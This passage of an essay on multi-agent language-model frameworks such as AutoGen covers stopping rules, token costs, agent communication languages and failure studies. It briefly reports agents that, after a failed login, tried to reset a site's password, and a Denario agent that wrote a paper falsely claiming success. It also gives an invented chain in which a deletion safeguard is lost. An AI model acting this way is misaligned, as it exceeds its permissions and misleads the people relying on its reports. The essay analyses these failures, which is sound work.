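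A message limit always ends the run, whether or not the task is finished. Microsoft first ran the haiku team with a limit of three messages, including the user's request. The run ended after the critic's objection, before the poet could respond. Microsoft then continued the conversation with the same limit. The critic approved the new version in the second message, but the run continued for a third, in which the poet thanked the critic and offered further help.

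Developers can limit cost by setting a budget for the tokens that models read, the tokens they write, or the total. The team checks the budget only after a response, so the last response can exceed it. The budget also counts only the tokens that agents report in their messages. A model that only selects speakers sends no such messages, so the tokens it reads apparently don't count. Like a limit on messages, a token budget can cut off work that is nearly finished, or let a pointless exchange continue until the budget runs out.

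An external signal, such as a "Stop" button, lets a person or another program end the run. People can recognise a pointless exchange that a keyword check would miss, though they may also mistake normal retries for one. The signal takes effect only at the next check, after the current agent has responded, so an email that the agent is already sending may still go out.

Agents that stop too late can do more than waste tokens. While Fourney and colleagues were developing Magentic-One, a misconfigured test kept the agents from logging in to a website. The agents kept trying until the site temporarily suspended the account, then tried to reset the password.

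Developers can combine stopping conditions with "or" and "and". Microsoft's third haiku run is set to stop after ten messages or when the critic approves, and it ends after the approval, as intended. With "and", the run would need both, so the ten-message limit would not stop the conversation if the critic never approved.

A tool can also replace the keyword. Microsoft gives the critic a function called `approve`, and the run stops when the critic calls it. A model is less likely to call a function by accident than to mention a word. But the function returns nothing, so the last message is "None", and the program has to look further back for the poem.

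### The cost of a shared transcript

The haiku team also shows how agents have more to read as a conversation goes on. In the first five model calls, they read 30, 70, 181, 234 and 279 tokens. Microsoft later put the same poet agent in a new team and gave it the same request. This time the agent read 467 tokens in the first call instead of 30, presumably because it still had the earlier conversations in its context.

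A full estimate has to include the task prompt, which every speaker reads again along with the earlier messages. If the prompt has *p* tokens and each message has *m*, the speaker at turn *t* reads *p* + (*t* − 1)*m* tokens. Over *T* turns this adds up to

*Tp* + *mT*(*T* − 1)/2.

With a 1,000-token prompt, 500-token messages and 20 turns, the prompt contributes 20,000 tokens and the messages 95,000, for a total of 115,000. If a model also reads the transcript before each turn to pick the speaker, the total doubles to about 230,000. A fixed rotation avoids this second reading.

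Speakers read more tokens in later turns than in earlier ones, so doubling a token budget less than doubles the number of turns. The speakers read 32,500 tokens in the first ten turns, and a budget of twice that, 65,000 tokens, runs out during the fifteenth.

Now suppose the same 20 steps form a chain in which each step reads only the task and the previous message. The steps read 20 × 1,000 + 19 × 500, or 29,500 tokens in total, about a quarter of what the speakers read in the group chat. The models write the same amount in both designs. This reduction depends on later steps not needing older messages. If step 12 depends on something from step 3, every step in between has to repeat it, or the developer has to pass it on separately.

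The saving comes from restricting what each step reads, which a graph doesn't necessarily do. A graph that forwards the whole transcript along every edge uses the same 115,000 tokens as the group chat. AutoGen's experimental graph feature, GraphFlow, works much like this. Its edges determine which agent acts next, but Microsoft notes that it broadcasts messages to all agents, so it saves only the model calls that would otherwise select speakers.

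Agents in a group chat can also read fewer tokens without the chat becoming a chain. If they clear their contexts after the tenth turn, as Magentic-One's agents do when the orchestrator makes a new plan, the speakers read 65,000 tokens over 20 turns, plus whatever the ledger adds, instead of 115,000.

With caching, many providers charge less for the opening part of a prompt if they have recently processed the same text, which suits a transcript that only grows at the end. But cached text still takes up space in the context window. The last speaker in the example still has 10,500 tokens in its context, compared with 1,500 for the last step of the chain.

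## What do developers gain from this design?

In the 2023 announcement of AutoGen, Wu and colleagues wrote that a conversation-based design "naturally handles ambiguity, feedback, progress, and collaboration". There and in their paper, they also claimed more specifically that models, tools and people can all take part through one interface, that programs need little code, that developers can build and replace each role separately, and that agents can change course depending on what they find.

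The AutoGen paper reports tests on several applications with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the scores are out of date, but the comparisons can still help explain where the gains came from. Adding an agent usually also introduced something else, such as a Python interpreter or a list of facts, and a developer might get the benefit of that addition without any conversation between agents.

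### One interface for models, tools and people

Wu and colleagues report that AutoGen's assistant and user proxy solved 69.48% of the 5,000 competition problems in the MATH test set, while GPT-4 alone solved 55.18%. But GPT-4 alone couldn't run code, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from conversation and how much from running code.

In the same month, *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of GPT-4 that runs its own code and reads the output, with no second agent. It solved 69.69%, almost exactly AutoGen's score. The match may be partly luck, because the paper reports only 42.2% for plain GPT-4, 13 points below the figure in the AutoGen paper.

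Zhou and colleagues also varied how much code the same model could use. Allowing one block of code raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points compared with allowing none. Removing the limit raised accuracy further, probably because the model could work in small steps and correct itself after an error or an implausible result. When the model also verified its answers with code, and the researchers took a weighted vote over several solutions, accuracy reached 84.3%. Most of AutoGen's gain on MATH therefore probably came from running code and reacting to the output, which a single agent can also do. However, AutoGen beat ChatGPT's code interpreter on a sample of 120 of the hardest problems, perhaps because AutoGen gave the model more detailed instructions.

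A person can join in through the same interface if the developer changes one setting on the user proxy. Wu and colleagues picked a geometry problem that none of the systems they compared had solved alone in three attempts, and gave each system the same series of hints. AutoGen then solved it in all three attempts. ChatGPT solved it in two of three with its code interpreter and two of three with the Wolfram Alpha plugin, and AutoGPT never solved it. Three attempts at one problem are too few to rank AutoGen above ChatGPT, which also accepts hints from a person. AutoGen's practical advantage is that the same program can run with or without a person involved. Wu and colleagues advise developers to start with a person taking part at every turn, and to remove the person once the program works on a small scale.

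### Less code

The main evidence that programs need little code is OptiGuide, a supply-chain assistant whose core workflow shrank from over 430 lines to 100 when Wu and colleagues rebuilt it with AutoGen.

This is a single program, rewritten by AutoGen's creators. They also merged two of its roles, one that wrote code and one that interpreted the results, so a simpler design probably accounts for some of the reduction in code. Much of the other code that was removed presumably moved into AutoGen, where developers don't have to write it but may have to understand it when something goes wrong.

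Wu and colleagues also timed one expert programmer who put ten questions about a coffee supply chain to OptiGuide and to ChatGPT with its code interpreter. Both answered eight correctly, but OptiGuide took about a minute and a half per question and ChatGPT took more than four and a half, mostly because ChatGPT couldn't run Gurobi, a commercial optimisation package. The programmer had to download the code and run it by hand. A single agent running on a computer with Gurobi would presumably have saved much of that time.

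A test with a web browser is better evidence that developers can reuse AutoGen's parts. Wu and colleagues paired the standard assistant, unchanged, with an agent that carries out mouse and keyboard actions. On 49 kinds of browser task, the pair had a success rate of 52.8%, only 3.6% lower than that of RCI, a method designed for these tasks. The result suggests that a developer can come close to a specialised system by writing one new agent, though it doesn't suggest that conversation improves performance.

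### Separate roles

OptiGuide also provides the best evidence for giving agents separate roles. Its Safeguard agent checks the Writer's code before the Commander runs it. Wu and colleagues compared this arrangement with a single agent that both wrote and checked the code, using 100 tasks, half of them unsafe. They scored each version by F1, which is high only if a system catches most of the unsafe code and raises few false alarms. Separating the roles raised F1 by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with GPT-3.5.

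The Safeguard had no extra tool or source of facts, so the separation itself is the most likely cause of the gain. A checker with a single job and none of the Writer's earlier reasoning in its context may object more readily. But this benefit hardly depends on conversation, since an ordinary function that sends the code to a second model and returns "safe" or "unsafe" would provide much the same benefit. The gain was also much smaller with the stronger model. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, but a separate checker may help less with current models than it did in 2023.

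Another experiment used ALFWorld, which simulates a household in text. Its tasks include putting a hot apple in the fridge, and some take more than 40 steps. In the two-agent version of the system, an assistant proposes each action and an executor carries it out and reports the result. The three-agent version adds a "grounding agent" that supplies facts such as "You must find and take the object before you can examine it."

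Wu and colleagues ran both versions with GPT-3.5 on 134 tasks. They also ran ReAct, in which one model alternates between reasoning and acting, but on an older model. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed.

| Type of task | ReAct | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place an object | 63 | 61 | 79 |
| Pick up and place two objects | 24 | 19 | 41 |
| Examine an object | 61 | 50 | 78 |
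| Clean an object | 52 | 58 | 64 |
| Heat an object | 48 | 57 | 70 |
| Cool an object | 71 | 67 | 76 |
| All tasks | 54 | 54 | 69 |

Recasting ReAct as a conversation between two agents brought no overall improvement, even with a newer model. The 15-point gain came with the third agent, and the results by task suggest that the facts it supplied were responsible. The assistant often acted as if it had picked up an object when it had only found it, which caused most of the failures in the "pick" and "examine" tasks. Those tasks improved by 18 to 28 points, while the others improved by only 6 to 13.

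A person wrote the facts after studying failed attempts and working out what the assistant didn't know. If those attempts were on the same 134 tasks, the improvement would probably be smaller on new ones. The grounding agent supplied the facts at the start and whenever the assistant proposed the same action three times in a row, so the timing didn't depend on a model's judgement either. A developer could program the same rule for a single agent. AutoGen did make it easy to add the facts without rewriting the other two agents, which supports the claim about modularity.

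In the chess program, a separate board agent enforced the rules in code. Wu and colleagues removed it and instead told both players to make sure that all moves were legal. Illegal moves then disrupted the game. They show this with an example and don't count how often it happened, but it is unsurprising that code enforced the rules better than an instruction to 2023 models.

### Plans that adapt

Among these experiments, the question-answering system with the "UPDATE CONTEXT" keyword comes closest to testing whether agents adapt to what they find. Its model used the keyword on 19.4% of questions, but that doesn't show how often the extra passages helped. To measure the benefit, Wu and colleagues told the model to reply "I don't know" instead, and the system did worse. The extra passages are the obvious cause, and the system fetched them only when the model used the keyword. A system that retrieved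 more passages for every question from the start might have gained as much, but it would have had to read more text each time.

In all these experiments, the developers fixed in advance who could talk to whom. Only the 12-task group chat pilot let a model choose among several speakers, so the 2023 results provide little evidence about the flexible conversations that were supposed to set AutoGen apart.

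Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues (2025), in *The Denario project*, describe a research assistant that combines flexible and fixed coordination to generate research ideas, analyse data and draft papers. (Chi Wang, one of AutoGen's creators, is a co-author.) The data analysis runs on AG2. A planner divides the work into steps, typically three to eight, and a reviewer comments on the plan. A control agent then passes each step to an "engineer" that writes code or a "researcher" that interprets the results. If the code fails, the engineer tries again, and an installer agent adds any missing Python packages. The paper-writing runs on LangGraph, where agents draft the sections in a fixed order. The division makes sense because debugging can take any number of attempts, whereas a paper has a known set of sections.

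Denario's agents can repair code within a step, but they can't revise the plan after the planning stage. "This is not how research is done," Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues write, and they intend to let agents change the remaining steps after each result. Plans also often became too complicated to work well when the reviewer commented on them more than once.

Denario can generate an idea either with LangGraph, in about 15 seconds, or with AG2, in about four minutes and for about a dollar. This isn't a fair comparison of the frameworks, because the AG2 version uses more expensive models and starts with five ideas instead of one. For designing a study's methods, a single prompt to a strong model takes about 90 seconds and costs ten cents, while the planning agents take about four minutes and cost 50 cents. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues warn that the slower option doesn't necessarily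 produce a better plan.

Experts on the team scored most of Denario's example papers above 5 out of 10, their mark for a normal paper, and three below it. The system also failed seriously on a problem about ring-shaped protein fragments. Its coding agents never managed to write the necessary numerical solver, but the writing agent produced a paper that claimed success. Denario's writing agents receive the plots and a written report of the results, but not the analysis code. This may have made the false claim easier, since the writing agent couldn't check whether the solver existed.

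### What developers report

Wang and colleagues studied how developers use agent frameworks, with data up to July 2025. They analysed general discussions of agent projects, as well as 11,910 discussions from projects built on ten frameworks, including 988 for AutoGen and 6,006 for LangChain.

Developers liked AutoGen mainly for getting started quickly. More than 78% of developers in the discussions named AutoGen and LangChain as good for rapid prototyping, and AutoGen came with over 200 example notebooks. The difficulties appeared later. About 31% of projects had failures or errors when connecting AutoGen to custom tools. AutoGen didn't cache the results of function calls, and it was slow when agents exchanged many messages. Developers also had to learn how to control the conversation in detail and how the asynchronous design worked.

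AutoGen 0.4 was incompatible with programs written for 0.2, and it split the community between several packages. Wang and colleagues conclude that AutoGen and LangChain were the hardest to maintain of the ten frameworks they compared. So writing less code at the start may have left developers with more work later.

AutoGen was more popular than LangGraph on GitHub, with about 51,400 stars compared with 20,600, but far fewer projects depended on it, about 3,900 compared with 33,400. AutoGen's split into several packages may have lowered its count of dependent projects.

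These figures are only a rough guide. GPT models summarised and classified many of the discussions, and developers are more likely to start a discussion when something has gone wrong. The paper is also inconsistent in places. For example, the share of problems attributed to the rules for ending a task is 25.6% in the introduction but 21.63% in the results.

### Agents in production

Discussions on GitHub include many experiments and hobby projects. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams whose systems have real users, held between April and November 2025. Seventeen teams had written their own software that called the models directly, and only three used an outside framework. Sixteen used workflows with steps defined in advance. In one insurance system, for example, an agent works through each subtask on its own, but it always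 starts with coverage, then moves to medical necessity and then to risks.

The teams said they avoided frameworks because they needed to fit the agents into their companies' existing systems, some companies prohibited certain outside libraries, and the basic agent loop was easy enough to write. That last reason weakens the case for AutoGen's savings in code, at least for experienced teams. Frameworks were more common in a survey by Pan and colleagues of people working on 86 deployed systems, where 61% used one, most often LangChain and LangGraph (25%). The interviews began with large technology companies in the researchers' network, which may be better able than most to build their own tools.

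In *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), a smaller study of 12 companies, only one company reported using multi-agent pipelines in production. It used them to delegate tasks and to reorder retrieved text by relevance. Seven companies had adopted only assistants for jobs such as writing and explaining code. The most important factor was whether a company could limit what the agents had access to and what they produced, not how capable the agents were.

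Some builders report using separate roles extensively. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a Researcher, a Code Fixer and a Criticizer that wrote, changed and ran training code in more than 220 experiments. The Researcher used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the other two used Claude Opus 4.6. The builders could choose the model for each role, a benefit Wu and colleagues had claimed for AutoGen, but they coordinated the agents with orchestrator code.

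## What does natural language carry well between agents, and what does it lose?

In AutoGen, a message can contain any text, and the receiving model has to infer what it means and how to act on it. The formal languages that software agents used in the 1990s left much less to interpretation, because agents had to label every message with the kind of act it was, and a standard fixed the meaning of each kind.

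### Messages that declare their purpose

One of these languages was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. *KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) describes it as a wrapper around content in any language the agents share. The wrapper names a speech act, meaning what the sender is doing by sending the message, such as asking or telling. In the paper's example, an agent uses `ask-one` to request a single answer about the price of IBM shares. It would use `ask-all` to request every matching answer in one reply, or `stream-all` to get them in separate replies. *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages* (Labrou, Finin and Peng, 1999) also shows the reply, a `tell` message that gives the price as 14 and repeats the question's label.

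The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, developed a second language with much the same structure, FIPA-ACL. In an example from FIPA (2002), agent *i* wants agent *j* to deliver a box:

| Part of the message | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Speech act | `request` | The sender wants the receiver to do something |
| Sender and receiver | *i* and *j* | Addresses |
| Content | deliver `box017` to location (12, 19) | The action |
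| Language | `fipa-sl` | The language of the content |
| Protocol | `fipa-request` | The expected sequence of messages |
| Reply label | `order567` | Lets *i* match the reply to this order |

Agent *j* answers with `agree` and adds that the order has low priority. It could also answer with `refuse`, which the lecture notes *ACL & Protocols* define as turning down an action and explaining why. If *j* tries to deliver the box and fails, it sends `failure`, and *i* may then believe that delivery was possible when *j* tried but hasn't happened. A `not-understood` message means that *j* has done nothing because it couldn't interpret the request.

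Agent *i* needs these distinctions to decide what to do next. After a refusal it can ask another agent, after a failure it might try again, and after `not-understood` it has to change the message. A few lines of ordinary code can make this choice by checking the name of the speech act. If *j* replied in English, "Sorry, I couldn't do that one", *i* would need a language model to guess which of the three had happened.

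The labels also let programs route messages whose content they can't read. In KQML, an agent that doesn't know whom to ask can send its question to a facilitator, an agent that keeps track of what the others can answer. If the message is labeled `broker`, the facilitator forwards the question to a suitable agent and passes the answer back, whereas with `recruit` that agent replies directly to the one that asked.

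FIPA defined its speech acts in formal logic. Agent *i* may `inform` agent *j* of a statement φ only if

Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ).

The first part means that *i* believes φ. The second means that *i* doesn't think *j* already has a view on φ, whether a firm belief (Bif) or an uncertain one (Uif). The intended effect is Bⱼφ, that *j* comes to believe φ, but under FIPA this depends on *j*'s trust in the sender.

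Fixed meanings were supposed to let agents from different developers work together, but using them took a lot of work. The wrapper didn't define the content, so the agents also had to share a content language and an ontology, which is a set of terms with agreed definitions. For example, two delivery programs would need the same idea of "deliver" and the same coordinate system. Finin and colleagues noted that no content language was universally accepted, and they expected many ontologies instead of one.

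The definitions could also rule out ordinary messages. Under FIPA's rule, an agent can't use `inform` to confirm a price both sides have just agreed on, because it knows the other agent already believes it. One formal definition of KQML's `tell` required the sender to know that the receiver wanted the information. Labrou and colleagues point out that this prevented agents from volunteering anything, and the proposed fix was another speech act, `proactive-tell`. It's also unclear how anyone could check from outside whether a program believes what it sends.

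Developers didn't always use the formal meanings. The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* explains that JADE, a platform for building FIPA agents, didn't explicitly account for them. The add-on introduced basic checks, such as rejecting an `inform` message that contained an action instead of a statement. Singh (2018), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, writes that the standard meanings were rarely adequate, so developers added their own and left them undocumented. Two programs could then use the same word for different things, which the standards were supposed to prevent.

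### What free text adds

A message in English doesn't require prior agreement about its form. Suppose the writer in the spreadsheet example discovers that half the prices are in dollars and half in euros. It can report this in a sentence and ask which currency the user wants, although nobody designed a message type for mixed currencies. With KQML or FIPA-ACL, the developers would have needed to add terms for this beforehand.

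Misunderstandings are also easier to repair. FIPA's `not-understood` message includes a reason, but according to the standard, the receiver may not understand the reason either. A language model can ask whether "last quarter" means the calendar quarter or the company's financial quarter. ChatDev's assistants did something like this in 2023, when they asked for missing details before answering. But a model has to notice that a message is unclear before it can ask, and it has no reason to question a wrong reading that seems plausible.

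People can also read the messages. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents (2023)*, a survey, says humans can easily understand natural-language communication between agents. *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving (2024)* argues that discussion logs help with the "black box problem", the difficulty of seeing why a model produced its answer. They help only partly, because a log shows what the agents sent each other but not necessarily how they arrived at it. In AutoGen's maths run, for example, the model's explanation described a function that its program never used.

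### Formats and ambiguity

A free-text message may lack what the next program needs, or may not be in a form it can read. *MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reimplemented more than 20 multi-agent methods and examined why some of them failed. One of these methods, AgentVerse, first requires a model to list a set number of agents in a particular format. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small and now outdated model, formatting problems that left the system without a final answer caused 52.89% of AgentVerse's failures on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and 57.44% on the MATH problems. The remaining failures were wrong answers.

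Huang and colleagues picked this model because its results were unusually bad. Of the four Qwen sizes they tested, only the two smallest had this trouble on MMLU-Pro, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. But whatever the model's size, an unexpected format can stop the work when ordinary code has to read the model's text, even if the reasoning is sound.

The scoring of these tests had the same problem. With the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, AgentVerse scored 79.0% on MATH when a language model compared its answers with the correct ones, but 25.6% when fixed text-matching rules were used. Huang and colleagues checked the scoring methods against human judgement. The two that used language models agreed with people more than 98% of the time, while the best rule-based method agreed 65% of the time. So a program that receives free text often needs a model to read it, which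 costs more and can introduce errors.

Mismatched formats also occur between two language-model agents. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, searched records of failed runs for cases where one agent misjudged what another knew or needed. In one case, an agent that controlled Spotify needed an access token, but a supervising agent was working with the account password. In another, a coder agent wrote the hour of a scheduled job as a full time, such as 09:00, in a field that accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 23. The tester agent then tested the schedule without checking the format.

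A type check would have caught the second mistake but not necessarily the first. A password and an access token are both strings, so a field that accepts any string would accept either. To catch the first mistake, the developer would have to define a separate type for access tokens, and would probably think of this only after seeing the mistake.

A correctly formatted message can still be ambiguous. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "a car is coming", which could be information, a warning or an order to get out of the way. In FIPA-ACL, the sender would have to choose between `inform` and `request`. Language models can often infer the purpose from context, but the sender and receiver may not have the same context.

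### How a constraint disappears

When agents pass instructions along a chain, each one may rephrase them. In the invented example below, every step is an ordinary summary.

| Sender and receiver | Message | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| User to planner | Move the customer records to the new database by Friday. Don't delete the old copy until Maria has confirmed in writing that the totals match. | Nothing |
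| Planner to coordinator | Move the customer records by Friday. The old copy can go once Maria confirms the totals. | The confirmation must be in writing |
| Coordinator to database agent | Move the records by Friday and delete the old copy once the totals check out. | Maria has to confirm them |
| Database agent to script writer | Move the records, compare the totals, then delete the old copy. Due Friday. | Deletion depends on the result |

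The script writer produces a program that compares the totals and then deletes the old copy whether or not they match, and Maria never hears about it. A reviewer who compared each message only with the previous one might have approved all three retellings, since each removes just one detail. All three include the deadline, perhaps because it is short and every agent needs it.

Small losses add up quickly. Suppose each retelling has a 95% chance of preserving a given constraint, and no agent can restore a lost one. The constraint then survives three retellings with probability 0.95³, or about 86%. If the task has five such constraints and the losses are independent, all five survive three retellings with probability 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. The 95% is an assumption, and real losses are unlikely to be independent, because a model that shortens a message may well drop several constraints at once.

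When language models exchange messages, the meaning can shift gradually over several rounds without an obvious error at any step. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this semantic drift and argue that it breaks an assumption of classical coordination theory, whose formal models assume that a program sends either the right message or the wrong one. They add that classical theory also typically relies on messages of a declared type and programs that always respond to the same input in the same way, neither of which language models provide.

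The argument about drift seems right, although their experiment compares ways of organising agents that forecast prediction markets and doesn't measure drift directly. The point about predictable responses is weaker, because CSP, one of the formal languages they mention, has an operator for choices that an outside observer can't predict. A developer can restore declared types, as AutoGen's Core layer does, but a text field inside a typed message can still drift.

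How much an agent relies on retelling depends largely on which messages it sees. In a group chat with a shared transcript, the script writer could have read the user's original instruction. A chain that forwards the original task to every step, like the one in the earlier token calculation, would also have prevented this accident.

Even one message can leave out a great deal. An agent that summarizes 50,000 tokens of contracts in a 200-token report has to choose what to include, often without knowing how the recipient will use the report. The recipient can ask questions, but it can't tell from the report which clauses the sender left out.

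### When every agent holds a piece

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can solve a problem when each has only part of the data. In the simplest tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, each agent can process its own share and send one result to a collector. In the middle tasks, agents mostly need information from their neighbours. In the hardest tasks, such as sorting a list spread across all the agents, any agent may need data from any other. Every agent then has to submit the complete answer.

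Liu and colleagues ran 30 tasks with teams of 2 to 100 agents, three open models and three ways to communicate, totaling 1,620 runs. The agents chose what to send, to whom and when. The average success rate was 36.9% with DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% with GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% with Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B.

To find out how much of the difficulty came from dividing the data, they also gave all of it to a single agent. The table shows success rates in percent for GPT-OSS-120B. The data grew with team size, so the single agent also did worse in the later rows.

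| Team size | Simplest tasks, one agent | Simplest tasks, team | Hardest tasks, one agent | Hardest tasks, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 41.0 |
| 10 | 76.7 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 33.3 | 18.0 | 26.7 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

So splitting the data made results worse at every size shown, even when each agent had far less to read. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate competently but fail to combine what they receive. They point out that DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88.0% for partial correctness on the simplest tasks but succeeded only 62.0% of the time, and infer that the agents had nearly all the information they needed. That doesn't follow, because partial correctness on these tasks measures how many agents gave an answer close to the right one, and an agent can come close without having received all the data.

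Their analysis of about 300 runs is more informative. The most common failure, in 37.2% of runs, was that agents submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others. One agent in a team of 100 contacted only 28 before answering 208 instead of the correct 114. In 29.9% of runs the agents submitted different answers, and in 28.6% an agent had all the data but calculated wrongly. (A run could have more than one of these problems.) Only the last problem clearly fits the claim about combining information. The first is largely a failure to decide when to stop, and a program could reduce it by counting the reports and blocking any answer until all had arrived.

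The agents were better at finding a sensible pattern of communication. When 20 of them looked for the largest number, nearly all sent their results to the same agent, although no one had appointed it. But on the hardest tasks, a self-appointed leader made the results worse because it had too much data to process.

These results don't show that English was the cause, because Liu and colleagues didn't run the same tasks with a formal message language. They compared direct messages, broadcasts and shared files, but no option was best for every model. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best with broadcasts (40.4%) and GPT-OSS-120B with direct messages (20.3%). They tested no closed models, and the strongest models now available might do considerably better.

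### The case for returning to formal languages

La Malfa and colleagues, who include the multi-agent systems researcher Michael Wooldridge, think that developers have ignored decades of work on agent communication. They consider natural language ambiguous, expensive and prone to losing information. They would have one agent ask another to summarise a file by sending the file in a structured format and the instruction in a message that declares its speech act (here, a request). They fear that failures caused by ambiguous language will be hard to inspect, fix and prevent.

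Their evidence is mostly indirect. They blame an overreliance on natural language for CAMEL's agents swapping roles and getting stuck in endless exchanges. But CAMEL used GPT-3.5, which was trained to answer users, not to instruct another model, and that might explain the swapped roles just as well. A fairer test would give the same model the same task twice, once with free text and once with declared speech acts.

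La Malfa and colleagues also discuss objections to their view. One is that a simple orchestrator is enough for most practical tasks, so agents don't need a richer language. Another is that better models will have fewer problems with memory and made-up facts. On cost, they cite one method that reduced token use by 28% to 73% by removing unnecessary messages, and another that cut the tokens models read by 22% on average. They reply that both methods must be re-optimised for each new task.

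The history of KQML and FIPA-ACL is probably a stronger objection. If their standard meanings were rarely adequate for ordinary programs, they are unlikely to suit agents whose main advantage is handling unforeseen requests. But language models make structured messages much easier to use, since a model can fill in a form from a description of its fields and can often translate between two forms.

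Wooldridge was more positive a year later. In the abstract of his keynote, *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs* (2026), he writes that language models have "given new life to our old dream" of cooperating expert programs. He also notes the rapid spread of two standards, MCP, which connects models to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to each other. Like KQML, A2A standardises the wrapper and leaves the content open, so agents can use ordinary English.

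### Remedies and their price

MetaGPT addressed this problem by having agents exchange documents with set sections. A template lists what the sender should include and shows the recipient where to find it. But someone has to design one for each kind of work, and an unexpected problem may not fit under any of its headings. Templates also don't prevent agents from misjudging each other. Ishfaq and Melo found 39 clear cases of this, 36 of them in MetaGPT. That doesn't mean MetaGPT is especially prone to the problem, since 217 of the 242 runs they examined were also from MetaGPT.

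Typed fields also let a program reject a message that lacks a required field or has the wrong kind of value. Some graph-based frameworks apply the same check between steps. In the database example, the user's condition could have its own field, which ordinary code copies unchanged into every later message. The script writer would then receive the exact words about Maria, even if the agents rephrased the rest. But the developer has to know in advance that such conditions matter, and a rejected message requires another model call. The check also covers only the form, so a wrong date in the right format still passes.

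Agents could also negotiate a format themselves. La Malfa and colleagues describe proposals in which agents use natural language to set up an exchange and deal with errors, and structured messages for routine communication. This reduces total token use only if the agents exchange enough messages. If the negotiation takes 2,000 tokens and then saves 150 per message, the total is lower only from the fourteenth message onward. A mistake in the agreed format would affect every message until someone noticed it.

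The most radical option is for agents to exchange their models' internal states instead of text. A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, which it uses to calculate the next token. When it writes a message, it reduces these numbers to a sequence of words, and the recipient has to compute new numbers from them. Passing the numbers directly could avoid some of the information loss and save the recipient from processing the same material again. But different models use different numbers for the same meaning, so they need a trained converter between them. Developers also need access to the models' internals, which commercial providers generally don't offer.

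People would lose the readable transcript. Maria couldn't check whether her condition had reached the script writer, and a keyword could no longer end the conversation. A model could translate the numbers into English for her, but that would be one more retelling, with no original text to compare it with.

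## How do conversations among agents go wrong?

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 traces (complete records of runs) from seven multi-agent systems, including AG2, ChatDev, MetaGPT and Magentic-One. They used 150 of the traces to build MAST, a list of 14 failure modes in three groups. Much of the later work on the subject either uses MAST or disputes it.

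The annotators labelled traces independently, compared the results and revised their definitions until they reached a kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the annotators agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. A language model then labelled the full collection, and its agreement with the human labels was somewhat lower, at 0.77.

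The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. They ran on different benchmarks, so these rates can't be used to rank them. The table shows how the recorded failures divide among the 14 modes.

| Group | Failure mode | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8 |
| | Stepping outside the assigned role | 1.5 |
| | Repeating steps | 15.7 |
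| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8 |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4 |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Restarting the conversation | 2.2 |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8 |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4 |
| | Withholding information | 0.8 |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9 |
| | Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2 |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Stopping too early | 6.2 |
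| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2 |
| | Checking incorrectly | 9.1 |

The shares add up to 100%, so each one is a percentage of all failures, not of all runs. Stopping too early and not recognising when to stop together make up 18.6% of failures.

Four of these modes could occur in the spreadsheet task like this (the traces are invented):

| Failure mode | Trace |
|---|---|
| Repeating steps | The runner reports that the file has no column named "price". The writer apologises and sends the same code again, and the runner reports the same error. |
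| Ignoring another agent's input | The checker points out that half the prices are in euros. The writer thanks the checker, tidies the code and averages both currencies together. |
| Failing to ask for clarification | The file has columns named "unit_price" and "list_price". The writer picks one without asking the user. |
| Stopping too early | The writer tests its code on the first 100 rows, treats the output as the final answer and writes "TERMINATE". |

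Only the first of these failures would be obvious to the user. In the other three, the conversation ends normally and the user receives a plausible number.

A single run can have several of these problems at once. In one of Cemri and colleagues' examples, a supervisor agent had to log in to a phone app through a second agent. The second agent had access to documentation showing that the app required a phone number as the username, but it didn't tell the supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask, and the two went back and forth with failed login attempts until the task failed.

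### Repairs and stronger models

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the systems without changing the underlying model. In one, an AG2 program for maths problems, they gave the prompt a clearer structure and a section on verification. Separately, they tried a new arrangement with a solver, a coder and a verifier, in which only the verifier could end the conversation.

In ChatDev, junior agents in the simulated company had been closing discussions too early, so the new prompts let only the senior agent in each pair end a discussion. The new structure replaced ChatDev's fixed sequence of phases with a loop that ended when the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that all reviews were settled, or when the program reached a limit on rounds. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

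| | Original | New prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 with GPT-4, maths problems | 84.75 | 89.75 | 85.50 |
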